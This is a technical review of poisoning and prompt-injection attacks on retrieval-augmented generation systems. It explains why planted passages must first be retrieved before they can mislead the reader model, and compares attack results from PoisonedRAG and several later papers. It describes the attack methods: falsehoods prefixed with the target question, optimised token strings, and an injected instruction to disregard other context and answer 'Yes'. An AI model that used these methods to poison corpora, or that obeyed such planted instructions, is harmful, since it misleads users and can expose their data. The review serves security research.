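# Retrievability as a constraint in attacks on retrieval-augmented generation

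## What must happen before a planted passage can change an answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a few passages from an external collection and uses them to answer a question. This gives the model access to facts that its training data lacked, and an operator can update those facts by editing the collection instead of retraining the model. According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), Lewis, Perez and colleagues coined the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

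A RAG system has three parts: a corpus of passages, a retriever that scores those passages against a question and returns the best few, and a reader, the language model that answers from them. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) uses the term "reader" when describing such "retrieve-then-read" systems, but security papers more often say "generator". An attacker who can write to the corpus can try to change the answers without modifying the retriever or the reader. But a planted passage has no effect until the retriever returns it for somebody's question.

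### One question, step by step

When someone asks which river flows through Vienna, the retriever has already done most of its work. Lewis and colleagues, for example, took a snapshot of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut it into 21 million passages of 100 words, and ran each passage through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. Training arranges these vectors so that related texts lie close together. Cutting up documents remains normal practice. *Confundo* (2026) describes real systems as indexing chunks of bounded size, so the retriever usually ranks pieces of documents rather than whole ones.

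When the question arrives, an encoder (the same one or a partner trained alongside it) turns it into a vector as well. The retriever then compares the question vector $q$ with every passage vector $p$, typically by one of two scores:

$$q \cdot p = \sum_j q_j p_j \qquad\qquad \cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The dot product on the left grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths and always lies between −1 and 1. The choice between them can change the ranking. For a question at (1, 1), a passage at (5, 1) has a higher dot product than a passage at (2, 2), 6 to 4. But the passage at (2, 2) has the higher cosine similarity, 1.00 to about 0.83, because it points in exactly the same direction as the question.

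The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, and attack papers commonly set k to 5. For the Vienna question, these would probably be passages about the city and the Danube. The system joins them to the question, and the reader answers "the Danube". The other 21 million passages have no effect on that answer, though the reader's training does. On one question set, Lewis and colleagues found that their reader answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer.

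### Who can add text, and what they know

*Confundo* notes that many operators build their corpora from weakly curated sources. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which gave the field its standard formulation, lists ordinary ways to plant a passage: editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages or fake news, and, for insiders, writing to a company's private collection.

A malicious Wikipedia edit can end up in a RAG corpus even if volunteers revert it within minutes, as they often do with vandalism. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) explains that people who build datasets from Wikipedia use periodic snapshots, which keep whatever is on the page at that moment. The paper concerned training data, but a RAG corpus made from a snapshot has the same weakness. Zou and colleagues cite the paper's conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia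 documents in this way.

Web publishing needs no such timing. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) reports that the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own site that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, citing a championship that does not exist. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Those products search the live web rather than a fixed corpus, and his page probably had few honest competitors on the subject.

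Attackers can also plant passages by email, because an assistant that searches a mailbox treats every incoming message as part of the corpus. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in which a malicious email could extract sensitive data without the attacker interacting directly with the victim. The paper studies planted instructions rather than planted falsehoods, but the instructions must also be retrieved to take effect.

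What the attacker knows varies more from paper to paper than the shared vocabulary suggests. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) gives the common assumptions: write access to part of the source, no control over users' questions, and limited access to the two models. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, sort attackers by two questions, whether they can inspect the models and whether they know some of the data, which yields four types. Most published attacks fall somewhere between the extremes:

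- The white-box attacker of Zou and colleagues has the retriever's parameters, a fair assumption when an operator uses a publicly released retriever. Their black-box attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor query it. Neither attacker can read the corpus or query the reader.
- Chang and colleagues also call their setting black-box, yet their attacker can send any text to the embedding model and get its vector back, which is a considerable advantage when the aim is a high similarity score.
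- Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, assume an attacker who does not even know which embedding model the system uses.
- In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) the attacker sees only what any user of the public chat interface sees, asks a handful of questions there, and adds a single document.

All four let the attacker choose the target question in advance. *MIRAGE* (2025) treats this as a limitation of earlier work, some of which requires the exact wording of the question and some of which requires knowledge of the corpus. Write access is also an assumption, and Lu and colleagues say their evaluation does not cover whether a given deployment grants it.

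### The formal problem and its two conditions

Zou and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks M target questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ and a target answer $R_i$ for each; for the Vienna question it might be "the Rhine". Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the clean corpus, $\Gamma$ for the set of planted passages, and $\mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)$ for the top-k passages that the retriever returns from the enlarged corpus. The attacker wants the $\Gamma$ that solves

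$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\, \mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the reader gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The sum divided by M is simply the share of target questions on which the attack works.

The planted passages appear in this expression only in $\mathcal{E}$. If none of them reaches the top-k for $Q_i$, the retriever returns the same k passages as it would from the clean corpus, and the reader answers as it would have without the attack, apart from any randomness in its output. The retrieval condition is therefore that at least one planted passage must be among the top-k for the target question. A single planted passage meets this condition by outscoring the k-th best clean passage, whose score is the entry threshold.

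The generation condition requires the reader to give the target answer once it has the planted passage. An attacker who cannot see the corpus does not know which clean passages will appear beside the planted one, so Zou and colleagues instead test whether the reader gives the target answer when the planted passage is its only context. They reason that a passage that passes this test will probably also produce the target answer when clean passages are present.

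They call both conditions necessary, but the problem strictly requires only the retrieval condition. A passage can produce the target answer when it is the only context, yet fail to do so alongside four clean passages that contradict it. More rarely, a passage that fails alone succeeds in combination with others. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) built passages meant to yield the target answer only in combination with genuine evidence from the corpus. Of 311 attempts against the reader Llama-3-8B, 27 produced the target answer, and only 7 of those needed both the planted and the genuine passage.

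The two conditions can also conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will score very well in retrieval but supply no answer, so *PoisonedRAG* builds each planted passage from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to supply the attacker's answer.

### Success as a product

For a single planted passage, the two conditions combine into a short formula:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{fetched}) \times \Pr(\text{target answer} \mid \text{fetched})$$

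Suppose an attack targets 100 questions. The retriever returns the planted passage for 20 of them, and the reader gives the target answer on 18 of those, so the attack succeeds 18% of the time. A perfectly persuasive passage would raise that only to 20%, while a passage as persuasive as the original but retrieved for 80 questions would raise it to 72%.

The second factor covers only questions for which the retriever returned the passage. Giving the passage directly to the reader for all 100 questions measures a slightly different rate, because it includes questions for which the retriever might not have returned it. When the corpus holds little good material on a question, a passage may be easiest to plant and the reader may also be easiest to mislead, so multiplying two separately measured rates can give the wrong overall rate.

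The formula also assumes that the reader never gives the target answer unprompted. Dahal and Xiong checked this by running each target question against the clean corpus too. With Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, 17 of 100 clean answers already contained the target answer. The larger Llama-3.1-70B gave 8. A third reader, Mistral-7B, gave 19% on HotpotQA but 5% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Writing r for the chance of being fetched, g for the chance of misleading once fetched and b for this background rate, the fuller expression is

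$$\Pr(\text{target answer}) = r\,g + (1 - r)\,b$$

With the figures above (r = 0.2, g = 0.9) and a background rate of 0.17 on the unfetched questions, the measured rate would be almost 32%, but the attack would account for at most 18 percentage points of it. In real data, a single planted passage per question raised the number of HotpotQA answers containing the target from 17 to 60, but only 46 of those 60 had lacked the target in the clean answer. The background hardly mattered on Natural Questions, where 62 of 64 had lacked it.

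An attacker who plants several passages for the same question needs only one of them to reach the top-k. Their chances of doing so are not independent, since passages written for one question tend to resemble each other and to be retrieved or missed together. Planted passages also displace clean ones. With k = 5 and five planted passages retrieved, the reader receives no clean passage. Dahal and Xiong found that going from one planted passage to five raised the count of target answers from 60 to 96 on HotpotQA and from 64 to 92 on Natural Questions. Yet in 91 of the 92 Natural Questions cases, at least one of the planted passages was enough by itself to produce the target answer. The extra passages seem to help mainly by displacing clean evidence, and much less by adding up to an argument that none of them makes alone.

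An attack's retrieval rate also depends on the passages it competes with, including those planted by other attackers. In the experiments in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), passages from one method with very strong retrieval consistently took places in the top-k, and rival methods often failed because their passages were not retrieved.

### What the measures count

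The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. It does not measure whether the system would otherwise have answered correctly. In the default set-up of Zou and colleagues, the unattacked system answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so some successes may replace one wrong answer with another. The rate also depends on how the experimenter recognises the target answer. Zou and colleagues counted a success if the target answer appeared as a string anywhere in the output. When they checked the Natural Questions results by hand, the rate differed by at most eight percentage points.

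That agreement does not always hold, because a reader may mention the target answer in order to reject it, and string matching counts the mention. Dahal and Xiong had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the target. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, string matching found 60 matches, while the judge found 35 endorsements and could not decide on 9 answers. The judge agreed with human annotators on 64 of the 69 audited outputs for which it gave a definite verdict. Lu and colleagues account for the background rate by counting a success only if the clean answer had not already adopted the target. Rates from papers with such different rules cannot be compared to within a few points. Even with identical rules, the samples would be too small for that, since most experiments use about 100 target questions, and a measured 60% is then compatible with anything from roughly 50% to 69%.

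The retrieval rate is the share of target questions for which the retriever returns a planted passage. *PoisonedRAG* instead reports precision, recall and F1. Suppose an attacker plants N passages for a question and m of them reach the top-k. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

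With the paper's default of N = 5 and k = 5, precision, recall and F1 all equal m/5, where m is the number of planted passages retrieved. The paper's F1 of 0.96 for the black-box attack on Natural Questions therefore means that an average of 4.8 of the five planted passages were retrieved. With only one planted passage, recall is 1 or 0 for each question, so average recall is the retrieval rate. Precision, however, cannot exceed 0.2 and F1 cannot exceed one third, even if the retriever returns that passage every time.

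Average recall over several planted passages also doesn't show for how many questions at least one was retrieved. A value of 0.4 could mean that two of five planted passages were retrieved for every question, which is a retrieval rate of 100%, or that all five were retrieved for 40% of the questions and none for the rest.

Some papers use even looser criteria. Lu and colleagues report how often any planted passage reaches the top-k, how often one ranks first, and what share of the top-k is planted, but they warn that all three figures include passages planted for other questions. In their Natural Questions experiment, the index held 100 planted passages and only 115 to 127 clean ones, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the right passage was retrieved. Arzanipour and colleagues use the loosest criterion, formally defining a poisoning attack as successful if the retriever returns a planted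 passage, whatever the reader model then answers.

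## Why does a passage written only to mislead the reader often go unfetched?

However well a passage misleads the reader, it must first beat the entry threshold. Write $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ for the clean scores in descending order. The threshold for question $q$ is then $s_{(k)}(q)$, and a single planted passage $p$ reaches the top-k if

$$s(q,p) > s_{(k)}(q)$$

### The entry threshold at work

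Suppose the retriever returns the top three passages (k = 3), and the four best clean passages score 0.82, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.70. A planted passage must then score above 0.77 to be retrieved. One that scores 0.41 does not reach the reader, however persuasive its text is. If the attacker rewrites it and raises its score to 0.76, it ranks fourth and the answer is still the same as it would have been without the attack. At 0.78 it ranks third and replaces the clean passage that scored 0.77.

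Each additional place in the top-k is harder to take. For j planted passages to reach the top-k, the j-th best of them must outscore the clean passage ranked k − j + 1. In the example, two planted passages that both score 0.78 take only one place, because the second would have to beat 0.79.

Chang and colleagues print a slightly different condition, which seems to contain a slip. With $f(x)$ for the planted passage's similarity to the question and $E$ for the embedding model, they require

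$$f(x) > \min\{\tau : |\{D \in \mathcal{D} : \mathrm{sim}(E(D),E(q)) > \tau\}| \le K\}$$

The right-hand side is the lowest cut-off that at most K clean passages exceed. In the example this is 0.70, so a planted passage scoring 0.76 would satisfy the inequality and still rank fourth. For K = 1 the formula gives the second-best clean score, although the paper says it reduces to the best. Replacing "≤ K" with "≤ K − 1" fixes both cases. The error doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which check directly whether the passage is among the top five. The paper's later comparison of corpora uses the correct entry threshold, the score of the K-th clean passage.

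A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing the score needed for retrieval. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) compared search queries with toxic statements that had not been adapted to them. The average cosine similarity was 0.685 with the embedding model E5 and 0.016 with MiniLM, but no statement reached the top 10 with either model. With ANCE, a model that uses the dot product, the unadapted statements averaged about 698 and never reached the top 10. Adding an optimised ending raised the average by 3%, to about 719, and the statements then always ranked first.

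### What the reader's loss leaves out

In a reader-only attack, the attacker puts the passage into the reader's context by hand and adjusts it until the reader gives the target answer $R$ to the question $Q$. This amounts to minimising a loss, a number that falls as the target answer becomes more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reader}}(p) = -\log \Pr(R \mid Q, p)$$

Zou and colleagues built such an attack to compare with their own. They adapted GCG, a method devised for jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They put a row of exclamation marks where retrieved text would normally go, then used GCG to swap tokens (the word fragments that a language model takes as input) to make the target answer more likely. GCG requires the parameters of the model it attacks, so they used an open model, Vicuna-7B, as a stand-in for the system's reader. The procedure doesn't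 use a retriever or take into account the other passages in the corpus.

What the attacker wants to maximise looks more like this:

$$\mathbb{I}\big(s(q,p) > s_{(k)}(q)\big) \times \Pr(R \mid Q, p, \text{other fetched passages})$$

The reader-only loss treats the first factor as always 1. Two strings that mislead the reader equally well have the same loss, even if one has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and the other 0.1, so the loss does not steer the search towards the more similar one.

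Multiplying the missing retrieval factor back in would not help a gradient-based search. The top-k cut-off is a step function of the passage's score, equal to 0 up to the threshold and 1 above it. Its slope is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. Gradient methods use the slope to choose the next change, but here it is the same at a score of 0.41 as at 0.76. Attacks on retrievers therefore maximise the similarity score instead, which responds to small edits and can be computed without seeing the corpus.

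The reader and the retriever generally represent text differently, so lowering the reader's loss can't be relied on to raise the passage's similarity to the query as well. They usually split text into different tokens, and a token that strongly affects the reader may not be a single token for the retriever. Re-splitting text causes problems even within one model. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an earlier attack on retrievers sometimes did worse than pasting the query into the passage. They attributed this mainly to token sequences that changed when the attack wrote them out as text and the model split that text again.

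Embedding spaces also differ, even between one retriever and another. Chang and colleagues optimised short prefixes on eight embedding models, using questions about finance, and tried each prefix on all the others. On OpenAI's model, prefixes optimised for it brought their passage into the top five for 90% of questions, while those optimised for the other seven models did so for between 0% and 30%. Prefixes transferred much better in the opposite direction, with those optimised on OpenAI's model averaging 74% across all eight. All of these prefixes had at least been tuned to some retriever's measure of similarity. There is less reason to expect a string tuned only to a reader's predictions to be embedded near the question.

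### Landing near the question by chance

If the reader's loss gives no direction, the embedding of an optimised string may end up almost anywhere. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, work out how often a random vector would come close enough in an idealised case where vectors lie evenly over a sphere. With $\theta$ for the angle between the question and the passage to beat, and $d$ for the number of dimensions, the chance is

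$$\Pr(\text{closer}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\sin^2\theta}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. Geometrically, this is the share of the sphere's surface that lies in a cap around the question. If the passage to beat has a cosine similarity of 0.77, the chance is about 22% in two dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a common embedding size, it is below one in $10^{150}$.

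Real embeddings are far from evenly spread, which complicates the account. Many models crowd all text into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, which is why E5 gave unrelated statements a similarity of 0.685. To test the effect, Reimers and Gurevych used MS MARCO, a collection of web passages with real Bing queries. They built an index from the relevant passages for 6,980 queries and added random strings of letters and spaces. With 100,000 random strings in the index, at least one outranked the relevant passage for 2.1% of queries, rising to 7.0% with 100 million. With BM25, a method that matches words instead of vectors, no random string outranked a relevant passage.

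Gibberish can therefore outscore a relevant passage, but these rates are for the best of a very large number of strings. A single string drawn from the 100,000 had at most a 2.1% chance, and probably far less. The rate also grew slowly as strings were added. If every query had been equally exposed and every string an independent attempt, a thousand times as many strings would have pushed the rate close to 100%. Either the random strings resemble one another too much to count as separate attempts, or they succeed mostly on a small group of queries whose relevant passage scores badly, or both. A plot of the embeddings in the paper shows the strings clumped together, partly overlapping the region of the queries.

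A planted string could also be retrieved by chance if its vector happens to be a hub. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes how high-dimensional spaces produce a few vectors, called hubs, that are retrieved for a great many queries, and others, called anti-hubs, that rarely are. A planted string that is a hub would reach the reader even for unrelated questions.

A passage written only to mislead the reader is unlikely to be fetched, because going unfetched can be the normal outcome even for an ordinary clean passage. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 MS MARCO passages, and in one configuration 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any top 10. The 6,980 lists of ten could hold at most 69,800 different passages, so at least 30% had to be left out whatever the retriever did. Much of the rest were left out because hubs, passages that are retrieved for many different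 queries, repeatedly filled the top 10.

Search researchers were measuring this before neural retrievers existed, under the name retrievability. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) defines the retrievability of a document $d$ over a set of queries $Q$ as

$$r(d) \propto \sum_{q \in Q} f(k_{dq}, c)$$

where $k_{dq}$ is the document's rank for query $q$, and $f$ is 1 if that rank is within a cut-off $c$ and 0 otherwise. An attacker is interested in the same count over a much smaller set, often a single question. According to the paper, retrievability depends mainly on similarity to the queries, and it varies between embedding models even when the queries stay the same. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that one can predict it from the geometry of the embeddings before running any query, though that work used questions about entities in Wikidata and not planted text.

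Relevance does not guarantee retrieval either. Spitz (2026) notes in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* that a retriever that stores one vector per document cannot produce every possible combination of top-k documents unless the vectors have enough dimensions. For some questions, no query vector retrieves exactly the right set. This limit applies to both honest and malicious passages.

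### Three kinds of reader-only text

How badly reader-only text does in retrieval depends a great deal on what sort of text it is.

Optimised token strings, such as those from GCG, are mostly unrelated word fragments, so they should be about as similar to the question as random text is. A string may pick up a word or two from the topic, since words associated with the target answer can make that answer likelier, but the search keeps such words only if they make the reader more likely to give that answer. Zou and colleagues report an F1 of zero for these strings on all three of their question sets.

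Generic injected instructions tell the reader to disregard everything else and give a fixed reply. They are fluent, and a retriever can embed them as text about instructions and trusted sources, but that places them far from questions about rivers or tax. Using one instruction for every target makes retrieval even less likely, because a single vector can't be close to questions that are far from each other. Chang and colleagues found that such an instruction, on its own, never entered the top five on any of their 11 collections. A question about how to handle untrusted documents would presumably retrieve one.

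An instruction that quotes the target question, however, gets help in ranking from the quotation. Zou and colleagues included the question in the instructions they used for comparison, and they say this is why the retriever returned many of them.

**On-topic falsehoods** state the wrong answer as fact. Zou and colleagues obtained theirs by giving GPT-4 the question and the target answer and asking for a short text that would lead to that answer. They didn't ask for similarity to the question, but a text written to answer a question resembles it anyway. For example, a text claiming that the Rhine flows through Vienna has to mention Vienna and a river, which are what the question is about.

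The way people train retrievers strengthens the effect. Reimers and Gurevych trained theirs with a widely used loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retriever}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\tau \cos(q, p_+))}{\sum_i \exp(\tau \cos(q, p_i))}$$

Here $p_+$ is a passage that answers the query $q$, and $\tau$ is a constant that sharpens the contrast. The sum runs over $p_+$ and a set of other passages, most of which belong to other queries. One version of the training also included passages that a word-matching search returned for the same query. The loss falls as the query moves closer to its own answer and away from the rest, so the model learns what an answer to a given question tends to look like. No term in the loss depends on whether the answer is true, so a sentence that puts Vienna on the Rhine resembles an answer about as closely as one that correctly puts it on the Danube.

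A falsehood may even be easier to retrieve than honest text. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that clean passages generally cover broader context and lack the planted passages' concentrated overlap with the question. Those planted passages come from *PoisonedRAG*, and in its black-box version they begin with the question itself. Even without the question, two false sentences about a single fact should get some of the same benefit when they compete with a 100-word excerpt from an encyclopaedia article.

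A passage can share a question's topic without answering the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted a hostile description of Harry Potter in a corpus made from the seven novels, then asked 20 questions about how the books present him. Without optimisation, the description reached the top three for one of the 20 questions. The novels contain many passages about Harry Potter, and the description had not been written to answer any of the questions in particular.

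Even false passages written for one exact question are retrieved more often on some question sets than on others. Those used by Zou and colleagues filled nearly every place in the top five on HotpotQA, but fewer than half on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. One plausible reason is that HotpotQA questions are longer, averaging 17.6 words in the collections of Chang and colleagues, against 9.2 for Natural Questions and 6.0 for MS MARCO. A false passage that answers the whole question can name everything in it, while a clean passage often covers only one of the facts the question combines. This explanation is still a guess, since it rests on only three question sets.

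### Competition and corpus size

Whether a planted passage is fetched depends on what else the corpus holds. In the example with clean scores of 0.82, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.70, the threshold is 0.77, the third-highest score. If the operator adds ten million passages about gardening and none scores above 0.77 for this question, the threshold does not change. If the operator adds one passage that scores 0.80, the threshold rises to 0.79 and a planted passage at 0.78 is no longer fetched. As long as the search is exact, adding clean passages can never lower the threshold, and only those that score above it can raise it.

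Chang and colleagues' results fit this. Across 11 collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, they found no correlation between collection size and the success of their optimised attack, whose failures tended to occur where entry thresholds were high. The collections differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It also covers only optimised passages. The unaided instruction failed in every collection, so its results cannot show any effect of size.

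A relevant passage can be much harder to retrieve from a larger collection. Reimers and Gurevych started with an index of 7,433 relevant MS MARCO passages and added others at random until it held all 8.8 million. They scored each query by 1 divided by the rank of its relevant passage, or by 0 if that passage ranked below tenth. For their best model, the average score fell from 0.91 with 10,000 passages to 0.29 with the full collection, because the added passages included near matches that outranked the relevant one. The paper acknowledges that some of these were good answers that nobody had labelled, so the fall overstates the retriever's errors. This doesn't matter to an attacker, since a correct passage and a merely similar one are equally hard to outrank if they have the same score.

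Corpus size matters mainly because a larger corpus usually contains more near matches. If a topic has hardly any, as was probably true of hot-dog-eating technology reporters, a fairly weak page can reach the top-k even on the open web. An experiment that uses only a small sample of a corpus can accidentally create the same conditions, because the sample leaves out most of the passages that would have competed with the planted one.

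## How often do reader-only attacks fail in experiments?

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested several kinds of planted text on one RAG system. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three question sets and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question. For every question, they planted five passages in a corpus of between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, and the reader answered from the five that ranked highest. The retriever was Contriever, an openly released embedding model, and the reader was Google's PaLM 2. Both are now old. A newer reader could change the success rates below but not the F1 scores, because the retriever ranks the passages before the reader receives them.

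| Planted text | Natural Questions: success | F1 | HotpotQA: success | F1 | MS MARCO: success | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String optimised for the reader | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| On-topic falsehood | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Instruction that quotes the question | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| The question alone | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
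| The question followed by the falsehood | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Because five passages were planted and five retrieved, F1 equals the share of planted passages that the retriever returned. The last row is the black-box attack that Zou and colleagues propose. The row above it, which uses the question alone, is a retriever-only control. The optimised strings and the plain falsehoods are the reader-only attacks, and their results differ greatly.

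### Strings optimised for the reader

The optimised strings almost never reached the reader. Each question set had 500 of them, and the retrieval score rounded to 0.00, which means at most two ranked in the top five. PaLM 2 still gave the target answer to one or two questions in every 100, presumably because it would have given that answer without them.

Retrieval may not have been the only reason for the zeros. Zou and colleagues optimised the strings on Vicuna-7B and tested them on PaLM 2, and they acknowledge that it is hard to make such text work across language models. The strings might have failed even if they had been given directly to PaLM 2.

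*Glue pizza and eat rocks* (Zhao, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating the retrieval step. The attacker wants to make the reader produce harmful text, and can inspect the retriever but doesn't know what users will ask, so the same few planted documents have to work for every question. Each document has three parts: a string optimised for the retriever, an instruction in plain English, and a string optimised to make the reader comply.

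Without the part that targets the retriever, the attack becomes a reader-only attack. This version reached its goal in 92.9% of cases, a figure that only makes sense if the reader had already been given the document. But the retrieval rate was 4.1% on Natural Questions and 1.2% on MS MARCO, and the attack succeeded end to end in 1.35% and 0.38% of cases. With all three parts, the retrieval rates were 87.4% and 82.5%, and the success rates were 76.5% and 72.9%.

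On Natural Questions, multiplying the reader-only attack's 4.1% retrieval rate by its 92.9% goal rate gives 3.8%, almost three times the measured success rate of 1.35%. The likely reason is that the rates come from different sets of questions. Every goal and success rate in the comparison corresponds to a whole number out of the 520 harmful instructions in the test set (1.35% is 7 of them, and 0.38% is 2), but the retrieval rates do not. Clean passages beside the planted one may also have weakened its effect. Either way, a document that nearly always worked on the reader rarely succeeded when it had to be retrieved first.

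### Measuring the loss after retrieval

An attacker might hope to fix this by leaving the retriever in the loop and still optimising only for the answer. Zhao and colleagues tried this as a warm-up to their main attack. With $R$ for the output the attacker wants and the rest of the notation as before, they minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log \Pr\big(R \mid q,\ \mathcal{E}(q;\, \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)\big)\big]$$

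over the planted documents $\Gamma$, averaging over a set of questions $q$. The difference from the reader-only loss is that the reader now sees whatever the retriever returns, instead of a passage that the attacker has put there by hand. A document that the retriever leaves out therefore does get a bad score.

This also rarely worked, with retrieval rates of 7.0% on Natural Questions and 5.4% on MS MARCO, and success rates of 4.6% and 3.7%. During training, both rates stayed low while the loss fluctuated without settling. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the retriever and reader parts of the attack are hard to adapt to each other when they share one loss.

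The top-k cut-off may explain much of this more simply, since the search has no gradient to follow while the document is outside the top-k. If a change brings the document in, the loss can drop suddenly, and the next change may push it out again. That would look like the oscillation they saw, though they did not test this explanation. They also say little about the system except that it used Contriever, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a mixture of factual and synthetic texts. The result is therefore better evidence about this optimisation method than about how often such an attack would fail elsewhere.

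### On-topic falsehoods

Falsehoods written in ordinary prose failed much less often, though the rate varied by question set. They failed on none of the HotpotQA questions, 31% of the Natural Questions and 43% of the MS MARCO questions. With 100 questions in each set, the 12-point difference between the last two could be due to chance, but their differences from HotpotQA are too large for that.

The success rate on Natural Questions (0.69) can be higher than the F1 (0.48) because the retriever returned an average of 2.4 of the five falsehoods per question, and one can be enough to mislead the reader.

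On Natural Questions, attacks succeeded for 69 of the 100 questions. The row for optimised strings suggests that at most two of those answers would have appeared without any planted passage. If so, a rough estimate is that the retriever returned at least one falsehood for at least 67 questions. The same reasoning gives at least 55 questions on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, the retriever left out more than half of the individual falsehoods, but it left out all five for at most a third of the questions.

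The remaining failures could be of two kinds: questions for which no falsehood got in, and questions for which one or two got in and clean passages outvoted them. Another experiment by Zou and colleagues gives some idea of the mix. They fixed the number of planted passages among the five that the reader received, and on Natural Questions the success rate rose as follows:

| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
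|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

These rates would predict a success rate of about 79% if every question had received two or three falsehoods, and about 49% if 48% of the questions had received all five and the rest none. The measured 69% is in between, so the falsehoods were probably spread unevenly, with some questions getting most of them and others none. This comparison is rough because the passages in this second experiment began with the question. Zou and colleagues suspect that including the question makes the reader more likely to give the false answer, as well as making the retriever more likely to select the passage.

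The paper also uses plain falsehoods as the answer half of the white-box attack, with quite different results. On Natural Questions, their F1 was 0.93 and their success rate was 0.51. Presumably these texts had been adjusted for the retriever, an option the paper describes, and had lost some of their sense as a result. If so, they are no longer reader-only text, and the figures that apply to reader-only attacks are 0.48 and 0.69.

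### One instruction and 1,100 questions

Chang and colleagues got a much starker result in 2026. They took 100 questions from each of 11 collections in BEIR, a benchmark of search tasks from fields such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. For each question they planted one document, an instruction to disregard all other information and answer "Yes". The system used gte-modernbert-base, a newer embedding model than Contriever, and retrieved the top five documents by cosine similarity.

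Without an optimised prefix, the instruction didn't reach the top five for any of the 1,100 questions. The attack success rate, which excludes questions the system already answered "Yes", was therefore zero. Zero out of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% on any one collection. The limit drops to about 0.3% if all 1,100 questions are treated as interchangeable.

The instruction probably fell far short of being retrieved. Chang and colleagues also measured the similarity between a question and various injected texts, some of which started at around −0.1. Even on NFCorpus, a medical collection where competition from clean documents was weak, the entry threshold averaged about 0.64.

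They also tried a method from earlier work on a self-replicating email attack, in which the malicious email opens with a harmless company introduction taken from a source such as Wikipedia. The retrieval rate in their setting was again effectively zero, so fluent, innocent-looking text evidently doesn't help if it is about a different topic from the query.

### Why both results can be right

Chang and colleagues conclude that a retriever never returns unoptimised malicious text for natural questions, whatever the size of the corpus. Taken literally, that conclusion conflicts with the results of Zou and colleagues, who tested false passages that were not optimised against a retriever. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned 99% of them. Both papers use Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, so the choice of collection can't explain the disagreement. The experiments also differ in how many passages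 the attacker planted, which retriever the system used, and what the planted text was about.

The number of passages can't be the explanation. A falsehood that reaches the top five while competing with four others on the same question would also reach it alone, because removing the others can't increase the number of passages that outscore it. The F1 scores are therefore lower limits on how often a single falsehood would reach the top five: 48% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 36% on MS MARCO. The corresponding figure for the generic instruction is zero on all three.

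The retriever is harder to rule out, since neither paper tested both kinds of text with the same one. A newer embedding model might separate a false answer from a true one better than Contriever did, although the usual training objective doesn't reward this. But the choice of retriever is unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 99%. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, toxic statements unrelated to the queries also failed to reach the top 10 with several embedding models.

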